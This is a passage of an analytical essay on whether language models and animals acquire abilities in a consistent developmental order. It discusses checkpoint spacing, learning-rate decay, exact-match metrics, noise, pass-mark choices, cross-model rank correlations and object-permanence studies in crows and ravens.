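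Ties of this kind may have occurred in the main study of emergence order. Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over the full trillion would be about 50 billion apart.

Evenly spaced checkpoints are also a poor choice for the start of a run, when models change fastest. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the amount of training doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000 but grows by less than 1 per cent between steps 142,000 and 143,000. This is why Pythia has extra checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on.

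Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used those extra checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*. They found that Pythia models started to favour correct word forms, such as plurals and past tenses, before about 100 million tokens (around step 48). Checkpoints starting at step 1,000 would have missed this change. The researchers could not date the same change in Olmo 3 because its 7-billion-weight model has no checkpoints within the first 1,000 steps, which cover about 4 billion tokens.

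A researcher can find the crossing without testing every saved checkpoint by testing one in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half should contain the crossing, and so on. For a Pythia model, this takes about eight tests instead of 154. The search only works if the model's accuracy rises steadily. If the model passes, loses the ability and regains it, the search may find the later crossing instead of the earlier one.

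### Before and after the learning rate falls

The learning rate sets how far each training step shifts the weights. Many developers hold it high for most of pretraining and then reduce it almost to zero, which is called decay. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting good values. During decay they settle, and test scores rise. A checkpoint saved before decay may therefore fail a test that the same run would pass after a little more training at a lower rate.

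In *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) show how quickly this can happen. They kept the learning rate constant in the main run of a model with 8 billion weights and split off three branches, in which the rate fell to zero by 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. In every branch, scores rose rapidly once the decay began, and it lasted only about 210 billion tokens. When they lowered the main run's rate after about 10 trillion tokens, scores again rose sharply, especially on school mathematics problems and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Because some abilities gain more than others, decay could change the emergence order as well as bring every date forward.

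Running a branch for every checkpoint would take a lot of compute. Averaging the weights of several recent checkpoints takes less, and it cancels out some of the overshooting. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), by a team at ByteDance, tried this on models still training at a constant learning rate. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, averaging raised one model's score from 31.1 to 36.6 and a larger model's from 54.3 to 61.6. With a pass mark of 60, the larger model would pass only after averaging.

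The ByteDance team also split a run at 1.4 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate in one branch and holding it constant in the other. Averaged checkpoints from the constant branch scored well above the decayed branch at first and about the same later. This suggests that averaging is a reasonable substitute for decay. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports a smaller benefit of 2 to 4 points across 12 benchmarks, which mostly disappeared during the actual decay. That figure is slightly inflated because the developers tried three averages at each checkpoint and reported the best.

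Averaging checkpoints can also worsen results early in training, when many simple abilities appear. The ByteDance team found that, at 204 billion tokens, averaging checkpoints 16 billion or more tokens apart gave worse results than using the latest one alone. Averaging also makes it harder to tell when an ability appeared, since ten checkpoints spaced 8 billion tokens apart span 72 billion tokens of training.

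The safest rule is to treat every checkpoint in a timeline the same way. If only the last one has been through learning-rate decay, several abilities may seem to arrive together at the end of the run. Decayed branches should all follow the same schedule, because *WSM* (2025) found that the shape of the decay affects the final scores. Olmo 3's smaller model is hard to treat this way because its learning rate fell gradually over most of the run, so its checkpoints differ in how much decay they have had.

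In NVIDIA's run, the developers also switched to higher-quality text just as decay began, after 20 of the 25 trillion tokens. If an ability first appeared after that point, its date alone would not be enough to tell whether the decay or the new text was responsible.

### Testing an unfinished model

Every checkpoint should get the same questions in the same format. This is difficult at the start of training, when a model can't follow instructions and rarely produces a sensible answer. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct and an incorrect ending. After "I love", for example, "books." should become more likely than "book." The full stop is needed because "I love book" could be the start of "I love book clubs".

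Choosing between two endings is usually easier than producing the right one, so an ability will tend to emerge earlier on a test that compares endings. If a researcher tests grammar this way but tests arithmetic by asking for a written answer, the difference in format gives grammar a head start unrelated to how models learn.

In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give another reason to be careful with early dates. A language model's final step converts its internal state into a score for every token it knows, and the weights that do this, which they call the readout, also have to be learned. After 1,000 training steps, a Pythia model with a billion weights scored "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues applied the finished model's readout to the same internal state, "are" scored higher. The early model already had the information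 it needed to get the grammar right, but its own readout could not yet express it.

The Pythia readout reorganised mainly between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training. In an experiment with much smaller models, He and colleagues changed only how fast the readout learned. When it learned faster, the gap between what the model had encoded and what it could express closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Two models could therefore encode the same information at the same time but pass a test at different times.

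A milestone is something a system can do, so the date of the correct answer is usually the one that matters to a forecaster. But if two models acquire abilities in a different order very early in training, the difference may only reflect how fast their readouts learned. Brief fine-tuning before a test calls for the same caution because it can reveal an ability that the checkpoint doesn't show unaided.

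### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. The table shows the result for answers of different lengths.

| Accuracy per token | One-token answer | Five-token answer | Ten-token answer |
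|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

When accuracy per token improves from 0.80 to 0.95, accuracy on ten-token answers rises from 0.11 to 0.60. On a graph of whole-answer accuracy, the model seems to acquire the ability suddenly. This effect was central to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 argument that the choice of metric creates many of the reported jumps.

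The same arithmetic can also produce a false order of emergence. With a pass mark of 80 per cent, a model passes a task with one-token answers when its accuracy per token reaches 80 per cent, but it passes a task with ten-token answers only at about 98 per cent. If two tasks are equally hard per token, the one with longer answers will emerge later. Liu and colleagues scored all 91 of their tasks by exact match, so differences in answer length may account for part of the order they found.

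*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) cites studies that directly tested the claim by Schaeffer and colleagues and still found sharp jumps with continuous metrics, which give partial credit. The review also describes evidence that performance on a difficult task stays at chance until pretraining loss falls far enough. On this account, there is a real threshold in loss rather than in model size.

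Kendiukhov also describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and co-authors. After around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. The benefit rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. All-or-nothing marking can't have caused the jump, because the benefit is measured as a difference in average loss.

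Hong and Hong (2025) give a weaker example in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with only 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Several statistics of its vocabulary changed abruptly as it began to form proper words, but the ordinary loss curve showed no such change. Results from one tiny model provide little evidence about abilities like arithmetic.

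The two sides partly agree. As Hong and Hong note, Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps could be genuine. By 2025, developers had adopted much of the practical advice from Schaeffer and colleagues. For example, Ettinger and colleagues track small models with a continuous measure, the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. This measure shows improvement while accuracy is still at chance, and dividing by length reduces the penalty on long answers. Researchers still don't know which abilities would appear suddenly on any reasonable measure.

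An emergence order doesn't depend on the choice of pass mark. But if accuracy takes half the training run to climb from 70 to 80 per cent, setting the pass mark at 80 instead of 70 moves the ability's date by half the run. The dates of gradual abilities are therefore much less firm than those of abilities that appear suddenly.

A continuous measure can't fully replace the pass mark, because the probability of the right answer may rise a hundredfold while a wrong answer remains more likely. It makes sense to use the continuous measure to track progress, to use accuracy to decide when the model has the ability, and to keep answers similar in length across tasks.

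### Noise and early crossings

Even a well-chosen metric gives slightly different results each time. Suppose that a model's true accuracy is 0.70, the pass mark is 80 per cent, and the test has 20 questions. The model needs 16 correct answers and will get them by luck about 24 per cent of the time. If it stays at 0.70 for three checkpoints and takes an independent test at each, the chance that it passes at least once is

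1 − (1 − 0.24)³ ≈ 0.56

Over ten checkpoints, the chance is about 93 per cent. Because emergence time is the first crossing, one lucky result can make it too early, and no later failure can correct it. Closely spaced checkpoints narrow the interval in which a crossing occurred, but they also give the model more chances to pass by luck.

Adding questions to the test reduces lucky passes the most. With 100 questions, the same model would reach 80 per cent on any one test less than 2 per cent of the time, and on at least one of three tests about 5 per cent of the time. With 200 questions, it would pass any one test by luck about once in a thousand times.

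A researcher can also require several passes in a row. On the 20-question test, requiring two consecutive passes cuts the chance of a false crossing within three checkpoints from 56 to about 10 per cent. But the researcher may then record genuine crossings late, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.85 would pass two such tests in a row only about 69 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume new questions at every checkpoint. If the model always gets the same 20 questions and they happen to be easy, it may pass every time, and requiring consecutive passes won't help. But reusing questions makes checkpoints easier to compare, so a large fixed set is a sensible compromise.

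A model's scores also vary between checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined the last 30 checkpoints of a model with a billion weights, when it should have been changing little. Its scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, still ranged over 1.7 percentage points. If a model's accuracy is that close to the pass mark, this variation could easily shift when it first passes by several checkpoints.

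Repeating the whole training run with different seeds shows how much the results depend on chance. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, such as the initial weights or the order of the training text. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of the text. Benchmarks with noisy scores near the end of a run also tended to vary more between seeds, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86 (1 would mean a perfect linear relationship). Developers who can do only one run can use the variation in scores across its last checkpoints to judge which tests are unreliable. A study of emergence order still needs repeated seeds, because this method measures variation in scores and not in the date of a crossing.

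Researchers should fix the pass mark, the number of questions and the number of consecutive passes before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, someone with 50 noisy learning curves could try several pass marks and keep the one that gives the neatest order.

### Absolute and relative pass marks

A pass mark can be absolute or relative. An absolute pass mark is the same for every model, such as 80 per cent correct. A relative one is a share of the model's own best score on the task, such as 80 per cent. Liu and colleagues tried both, and the choice affected how similar the order of acquisition was across models.

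Suppose that model A eventually scores 95 per cent on a task and model B never does better than 40 per cent. With a relative threshold of 80 per cent, A passes when it reaches 76 per cent correct and B when it reaches 32 per cent. B might well pass first, even though it gets most of the questions wrong. With an absolute threshold of 80 per cent, only A ever passes.

A relative date also depends on what happens later in training. If training stops when a model's best score is 50 per cent, its pass mark is 40 per cent. If the developers continue training and the model reaches 90 per cent, the pass mark rises to 72 per cent and the date of emergence moves later, although the earlier checkpoints have not changed. Forecasters cannot calculate a final date until the run is over, which is a serious drawback. The best score is also likely to include some luck, since it is the highest of many noisy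 results.

Relative thresholds describe learning better than absolute ones when a model never masters a task, because they can still show when it made most of its progress. For Turner's purpose, however, a milestone should mean that a system can do the task, which requires an absolute threshold well above chance. The threshold can vary by task, as long as it is the same for every model.

### Stating the uncertainty

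The following invented record shows how the rules work together. A developer saves a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens and tests each one on two-digit addition. The pass mark is 80 per cent, and the model must pass twice in a row.

| Tokens read (billions) | 40 | 42 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66% | 81% | 74% | 78% | 82% | 84% | 83% |

Addition emerged at 42 billion tokens under the simplest rule. The stricter rule doesn't count the pass at 42 billion and places the crossing between 46 and 48 billion. The developer should report that interval, the number of questions and the rule, since "48 billion tokens" alone overstates the precision.

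The interval accounts for the gap between checkpoints but not for the choice of questions. To estimate the effect of that choice, the developer can draw a new set of the same size at random from the original questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the emergence times from the saved answers. In 1,000 such draws, addition might come before subtraction 930 times and tie or come later the other 70. If the split were closer to even, it would be better to call the two abilities tied. Repeating the calculation for several training runs with different random seeds would show whether the order also holds across runs.

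Some abilities never reach the pass mark during the run. For a run of a trillion tokens, Liu and colleagues give all of these an emergence time of 1,001 billion tokens, which ties them for last place. This is convenient for calculating correlations, but the value means only that the model had not acquired the ability by the end of the run. It is not an estimate of when the ability would have appeared.

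## Testing whether models share an order with one another

Once researchers have dated each ability in each model, they can test Turner's first assumption, that separately trained models acquire abilities in the same order. They usually measure agreement with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which compares two rankings of the same tasks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

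The main test is the April 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who propose an "Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis". It holds that models learn skills in a stable order during pretraining, learning the parts of a skill before the whole, even though nobody planned that order.

### Ninety-one small tasks

Liu and colleagues wrote 53 simple tasks. A model might have to copy a string such as "gTpigTHK", change "run" to "running", name a country's capital, translate a word into French, work out who "she" refers to, or do a sum in two or three steps. They also wrote 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires both the -ing form and capital letters, and translating "hola" into English and reversing the result gives "olleh".

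The models came from four families (OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. With an absolute pass mark of 80 per cent, the mean ρ over 45 pairs of models was 0.81. Values ranged from 0.64, between the largest OLMo 2 model and the smallest Pythia, to 0.93. The value for LLM360's Amber and Crystal was 0.87, although Crystal had trained on much more code.

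Models first learned to copy and to answer easy questions about pronouns. They then learned to change capitals to small letters and make other simple changes to text, followed by plurals and other word forms. Translation and other tasks that need knowledge came later. Multistep arithmetic and the harder reasoning tasks came last, if models learned them at all. This order fits Turner's guess about syntax and semantics fairly well, since models learned word forms before they learned to translate words.

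Some of the tests were so short that models must often have passed by luck. Three logic tasks had 12 questions each, basic arithmetic had 10, and one reading task had only 5. But lucky passes don't seem to explain the agreement. When Liu and colleagues required a model to stay above 80 per cent for three checkpoints in a row, the mean ρ was still 0.79. With a pass mark of 50 per cent, it was 0.86.

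### Whether the parts came before the whole

In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its two parts. It came before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. If the three tasks had emerged in random order without ties, the composite would have come last in about 25 cases and first in about 25. The parts clearly tend to come first, but an exception rate of 29 per cent is high for a rule that is supposed to place a system on a developmental scale.

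The count of 54 is probably also inflated. It includes ties, which are likely because the checkpoints are widely spaced. A composite that a model never learns also counts as following the order, because it can't come before anything. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing a word, and according to Liu and colleagues, scores on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training.

All three cases in which models learned the composite task before both of its parts involved finding a first letter. In the published examples, the simple task asks for the first letter of a sentence, "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use a single word. The simple task may therefore have been harder than the first-letter step in the composites. A composite task that seems to its designer to depend on a simpler one may not depend on it in the model.

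### The result that most limits the claim

The agreement depends heavily on using an absolute pass mark. When Liu and colleagues set the mark at half of each model's own best score, the mean ρ fell to 0.53, and at 80 per cent of the best score it fell to 0.50. The following pairs show how unevenly it fell:

| Pair of models | ρ, absolute mark of 50% | ρ, half of own best score |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.87 |
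| OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B | 0.72 | 0.09 |

At 80 per cent of the best score, the last pair's correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from no relationship.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to relative marks letting a weak model pass a task it can't really do. They think an absolute mark well above chance captures the moment when the underlying computation starts to work, and that these moments come in the same order across models.

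This explanation accounts for part of the pattern at best. If it is right, models of similar ability should agree even under relative marks. Consistent with this, the two small Pythia models lose almost no agreement, and the pair that agrees least is a small Pythia model and the largest OLMo 2 model. But the correlation between OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B drops from 0.91 to 0.49, even though both are small. The correlation between the two larger OLMo 2 models also drops, though less steeply.

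The two methods differ mainly on tasks that at least one model never masters. If a model ends up near 100 per cent on a task, 80 per cent of its best score is almost the same as 80 per cent correct, so the two methods give nearly the same date. If a model never masters the task, a relative mark still gives a date, while an absolute mark leaves the task tied for last place with the others that the model failed.

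That tie can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose two models are tested on ten tasks, A to J. Both learn A to E, but in opposite orders, and neither learns F to J.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F to J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in model 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 each |
| Rank in model 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 each |

The five failures share rank 8, the average of ranks 6 to 10. Spearman's ρ for the whole table is 0.72, even though the models learned A to E in opposite orders. If those orders were unrelated, ρ would be 0.86.

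The real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but they show signs of the same effect. With the 80 per cent absolute mark, OLMo 2 1B agrees better with Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with the larger OLMo 2 13B (0.72), as we would expect if small models fail the same tasks. Agreement about which tasks are too hard is a real and useful regularity, but it doesn't show that models acquire abilities in the same order.

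A fairer test would calculate ρ using only the tasks that both models passed. The published correlations use all the tasks, so 0.81 may well overstate the agreement that matters to Turner's method. The figures near 0.5 probably understate it, because they include dates for tasks that a model never learned.

### Filling in a missing learning curve

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a model's internal workings contain information about the order. They tried to reconstruct the learning curve of a composite task without using scores on that task.

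1. They gave the model several examples of a task and recorded its internal activity at the point where it was about to answer. Averaging this over correctly answered prompts produced a list of numbers that represents the task, called a function vector.
2. They measured how close each pair of tasks' vectors were. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as they move apart.
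3. They set one composite task aside and collected the learning curves of the other tasks from the same training run.
4. They used the similarities to give each of the other tasks a weight, with a penalty to prevent extreme weights. The predicted curve is the weighted sum of the other curves.
5. They compared the predicted curve with the real one, and repeated the procedure for 26 composite tasks.

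In symbols, the predicted score at time *t* is

*â*(*t*) = **k**ᵀ(**K** + λ**I**)⁻¹**y**(*t*)

where **k** holds the missing task's similarities to the other tasks, **K** holds their similarities to one another, λ sets the penalty, **I** is the identity matrix and **y**(*t*) holds the other tasks' scores at that time. To take an invented case, if translation had a weight of 0.7 and capitalisation 0.3, and the model scored 60 and 90 per cent on them at some checkpoint, the prediction for that checkpoint would be 69 per cent.

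The mean R² for each model ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84, and the average error from 7 to 20 percentage points. R² reached 0.99 in one model for translating French into English and capitalising the result, but was only 0.51 for English into French.

R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve can score well if it has the right shape, even if it is too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks to make the predictions, OLMo 2 13B's R² rose slightly, to 0.86, while its average error more than doubled, from 10 to 24 points. Also, because most learning curves rise, even a crude guess would correlate somewhat with the actual curve.

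The method can't forecast a model's future scores, or when an ability that no checkpoint has yet shown will appear. To predict a task's score at 500 billion tokens, it needs the other tasks' scores at 500 billion tokens, which nobody has until training reaches that point. It also needs prompts that the model answered correctly on the missing task, so the model must already be able to do that task at least some of the time. The method could still spare a developer some testing of checkpoints that already exist.

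### Phases of learning, and what a new seed changes

More robust evidence of a shared order comes from much simpler behaviour. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) extended the work on word counts that Trott describes. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on one of two collections of text. The models included transformers, the design behind nearly all well-known language models, and two rival designs, Mamba and RWKV.

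They then tried to explain the probability each checkpoint gave a word by how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the context. At the peak, these three factors explained 86 to 98 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. Every model's predictions first followed word frequency, then relied less on frequency and more on five-word sequences, and finally stabilised. When the three designs trained on the same text in the same order, their predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards.

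The models entered the phases at different points in training. Larger Pythia models generally entered them sooner than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. The timing still differed when measured in tokens instead of steps. Michaelov and colleagues trained the Mamba and RWKV models on only about 2 billion tokens, so the comparison between architectures covers only the beginning of training.

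*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested how much changes when developers repeat a training run with a new seed. It added 45 runs to the Pythia suite, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. The models built up information about grammar and meaning mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, or about 2 to 20 billion tokens. Measures of this information followed very similar paths at different sizes, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

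Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs using Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It settled at about 0.5 between runs with different seeds. Two runs could therefore have similar scores on a science test but differ in many of the questions they got right. Two of the ten runs at the largest size also had sudden rises in loss and drops in performance. A sequence of broad stages can be reliable even when individual answers and occasional whole runs are not.

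### Why models might share an order

Models may share an order because some skills depend on others. The clearest examples come from small models whose workings researchers can partly trace. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in a small transformer. "Induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token after it will come next, formed later than the components that look back at the previous token. They formed in this order because induction heads use the information about previous tokens that those components supply. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a similarly regular sequence, across seeds and configurations, in models trained on algebra puzzles.

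Dependence between abilities is less convincing as an explanation of the whole order. Naming a capital city doesn't require forming plurals, yet models tended to learn plurals first. Even when a task does include simpler ones, models may succeed at it later just because they have to get every step right, as with long answers scored by exact match.

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, tested the effect of order by controlling which skills models practised and when. They trained a 70-million-weight model on several skills, always giving more practice to whichever was furthest behind, and then used the same sequence of lessons for a 12-billion-weight model. In one set of eight runs, the large model reached every target with 39 per cent fewer tokens in total than under uniform practice. In tests on academic subjects, reversing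 the sequence preserved only 6 per cent of the benefit. The order of training can clearly matter, and a small model can help find a good order. But the sequence is based on which skill needs practice next, and that skill is not necessarily the one the others build on.

A second explanation is that neural networks find simple patterns first, which fits the progress from single words to longer sequences. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, similarly found that image classifiers first learned roughly the same images as networks restricted to linear functions, before learning harder ones. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, found in an experiment with an artificial language that otherwise identical facts took more than four times as long to learn if they rested on what Picozzi calls deeper statistical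 evidence.

The weakness of this explanation is that "simple" is hard to define in advance. Calling a skill simple because models learned it early is circular. Intuition about which skills are simple can also be wrong. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that they learned its most abstract, global statistics first and local dependencies later. Liu and colleagues note that existing measures of function complexity can't rank tasks like theirs.

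The remaining candidate is the training text. Most language models are trained on large amounts of English from the web, so the same things are common or rare in their training text. Picozzi found that statistics of the training text predicted when models would learn facts left out of the original calculation. Under relative pass marks, the Pythia models' orders match one another far better than they match OLMo 2 13B's. The Pythia models share a training collection, but they also share a design and had much shorter training runs than OLMo 2 13B.

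Training text can't fully explain the shared order, because changing the text often changes the order only a little. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) followed 67 points of English grammar in small models trained on Wikipedia and books, film subtitles, news or web pages. Changing the text altered the pattern more than changing the random seed did, but they concluded that text explained the similarity between models "only very partially". A simple program that predicts words from counts of five-word sequences had a quite different pattern of strengths, even when it used the same text as a neural network.

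*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares when models acquired various criteria for good writing with how often the words in each criterion's name appear in a training collection. Models acquired "active voice" late even though its words are common, but they learned to break long proofs into lemmas early. The measure is crude because "active" and "voice" mostly appear in sentences unrelated to grammar. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), ordering the training text by word frequency instead of randomly mainly affected a few points of grammar. Scores on phrases such as "at most three", for example, fell by about 14 points.

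Hacohen and colleagues give the best evidence that the order depends on both the learner and the data. On a large collection of photographs, the orders in which different kinds of neural network learned the images correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. This shared order disappeared when they trained networks on some artificial datasets or on photographs with random labels. On a standard set of photographs, the order for AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers, correlated with a neural network's at only 0.35.

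### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Ordinary text mixes the three causes together, because simple skills tend to be common and also tend to be parts of other skills. An artificial language would let researchers vary them one at a time. Suppose it has a rule for forming plurals, a composite skill of forming a plural and then reversing the word, and an unrelated rule for past tenses that is exactly as simple as the plural rule. Researchers could make two changes:

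| Change to the training | Dependence predicts | Simplicity predicts | Frequency of the text predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the composite 100 times as common as plurals alone | Composite still no earlier than plurals | Plurals still first | Composite first |
| Teach plurals beforehand, instead of past tenses | Composite arrives sooner | No difference | No difference |

Each version would need many seeds, and the tests would need answers of equal length. If more than one prediction were partly right, the sizes of the delays would show how much each cause contributes.

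In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) tested something close to the second change. Before training a model with 254 million weights on 100 billion tokens of English, they trained it on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic. Other copies were first trained on matched brackets or on procedures such as sorting, or had no preparation. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the logic-trained model's final average was 87.4 per cent, against 80.3 for brackets, 76.8 for procedures and 77.3 for no preparation. It reached an average of 80 per cent about 36 billion tokens sooner than the unprepared model.

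All four models then read the same kind of English, so text frequency can't easily explain the gap between logic and the other exercises. The gap suggests that what a model has already learned affects its later learning, as we would expect if some abilities depend on others. However, Cheng and colleagues did only one full run of each kind, and logic might simply leave the weights in a state that makes anything easier to learn.

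### From easy tasks to general intelligence

A forecaster wants to know the order of abilities that the best systems still lack, but the shared phases are clearest before a model can do much of interest. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that a model with a billion weights could eventually do. Van der Wal and colleagues included harder tests, such as difficult science questions and logic puzzles, but every model in their suite scored at chance on four of the eight tests, so those four could not be ordered. Michaelov and colleagues found that the three simple factors explained least about the largest Pythia models late in training, when those models were pulling ahead on standard tests.

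Agreement is also easier to find when tasks differ widely in difficulty. Almost any two language models will learn to copy a string before they learn to solve a three-step sum, and a list full of such contrasts will have a high ρ. Linacre's warning about Guttman scales applies here too, since a wide spread improves the statistic without clarifying the order of tasks that are close in difficulty. Forecasting a leading system's next milestone usually involves such close cases, because several abilities may be almost within reach, and their order could depend on what data a company buys or which skill it decides to train.

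Of the three explanations, dependence offers the most hope that the order extends to harder abilities. If running a year-long project really requires noticing one's own mistakes, no system will run one reliably without that ability, however it was trained. But researchers would have to establish each such dependency separately, and the first-letter task shows how easily they can get one wrong. If the order comes from how often words appear on the web, there is no comparable reason to expect it to continue. Choshen and colleagues similarly qualified their own finding in 2021, warning that future models with very different biases might learn in different orders.

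## Testing whether animals and language models follow the human order

Language models could acquire abilities in an order that they share with one another but not with humans. Turner suggested, more boldly, that AI might roughly follow the order seen in crows, humans and other animals. Most of the evidence that any order holds across species comes from tests of young animals on a scale designed for human infants.

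### The object-permanence scale

Piaget thought children come to understand hidden objects in six stages, finishing by about age two. Newborns can't follow a moving object (Stage 1). Infants then learn to track it with their eyes (Stage 2), and to retrieve it when it is partly covered (Stage 3) and then fully covered (Stage 4). In Stage 5 they can find an object after watching someone move it from one hiding place to another. In Stage 6 they can work out where it went even if they couldn't see it move, for example because it was inside a closed hand.

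Before they master Stage 5, infants typically make the A-not-B error. In *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)*, Cornero and Clayton (2024) describe how an infant who has repeatedly found an object in place A keeps searching there after seeing someone hide it in place B.

In 1975 the psychologists Uzgiris and Hunt turned these stages into a scale of 15 tasks, which needs no language and only simple materials. This is the version for birds:

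| Piaget's stage | Tasks | What the bird has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–2 | Follow a moving mealworm, and look to where it will come out from behind a screen |
| 3 | 3 | Retrieve a partly covered worm |
| 4 | 4 | Retrieve a fully covered worm |
| 5 | 5–9 | Find a worm after seeing it go under one of several covers, or under three layers of cover |
| 6 | 10–15 | Find a worm that moved out of sight, inside a container or a closed hand |

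### Five young crows

In *Ontogeny of object permanence and object tracking in the carrion crow*, Hoffmann, Rüttler and Nieder (2011) gave the whole scale to five hand-reared crows, starting when the youngest were about 20 days old. Three times a week, an experimenter hid a mealworm and gave the bird 30 seconds to search. She wore sunglasses so that her eyes would not reveal where the mealworm was. A bird passed a task if it got the first three trials right, or five out of six.

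A crow can't pass a task before it is given that task, so testing the crows strictly in the order of the scale would have guaranteed some agreement with the human order. Each session therefore included the next task on the scale and two others that a program drew at random from those the crow had not yet mastered. The order in which the crows mastered the tasks still correlated with the human order at 0.815.

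There were three clear exceptions:

- In task 10, the experimenter carries the worm under a cover inside a small container and leaves it there. This is a Stage 6 task, but the crows mastered it before any of the Stage 5 tasks.
- In task 8, the worm passes under three covers in turn, in full view between them, and stays under the last. This is a Stage 5 task, but the crows mastered it later than every Stage 6 task they passed except one. They seemed to lose concentration during the long movement.
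- In task 15, a closed hand passes behind three screens and leaves the worm behind the first. The bird should search backwards from the last screen. No crow ever did.

The correlation also depends heavily on the easiest tasks. The crows mastered the first four in exactly the human order, but this is unsurprising, since a bird that can retrieve a fully covered worm can presumably retrieve a partly covered one. The ages that Hoffmann and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about 0.5 for tasks 5 to 14. On average, the crows mastered Stage 5 tasks at 11 weeks and Stage 6 tasks at 13 weeks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

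Randomising only part of each session left some bias towards the human order. After a crow passed task 4, it was given task 5 in every session but each later task in only about one session in five, or once every 12 days. The typical crow passed task 10 in the first session that included it, so it could perhaps have passed even earlier. The pass mark was also lenient. If each trial was a single choice between two covers, a bird that guessed would pass about one session in six, and some tasks took the crows more than ten sessions, which gave them many chances to pass by guessing.

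Some of the exceptions are compatible with a shared order. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that young New Zealand parakeets also mastered task 8 late and task 10 early. Two young rhesus monkeys mastered task 10 before tasks 7 and 9, and all three before task 8. In a 1970 study, even human infants passed tasks 9 to 13 before task 8. Perhaps the species share an order and the scale has task 8 in the wrong place. But then the details of the human order that crows are supposed to follow are uncertain.

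In *The Development of Sensorimotor Cognition in Common Ravens*, Jacobs, Kabadayi and Osvath (2019) watched five ravens from two to eleven weeks of age, looking for 37 behaviours that span Piaget's stages, from preening to pulling a string to fetch an object. They compared the results with earlier studies of twelve other species, including parakeets, cats, wolves, monkeys, great apes and humans. All thirteen species went through the stages in the same order, but the ravens went through them much faster than the rest.

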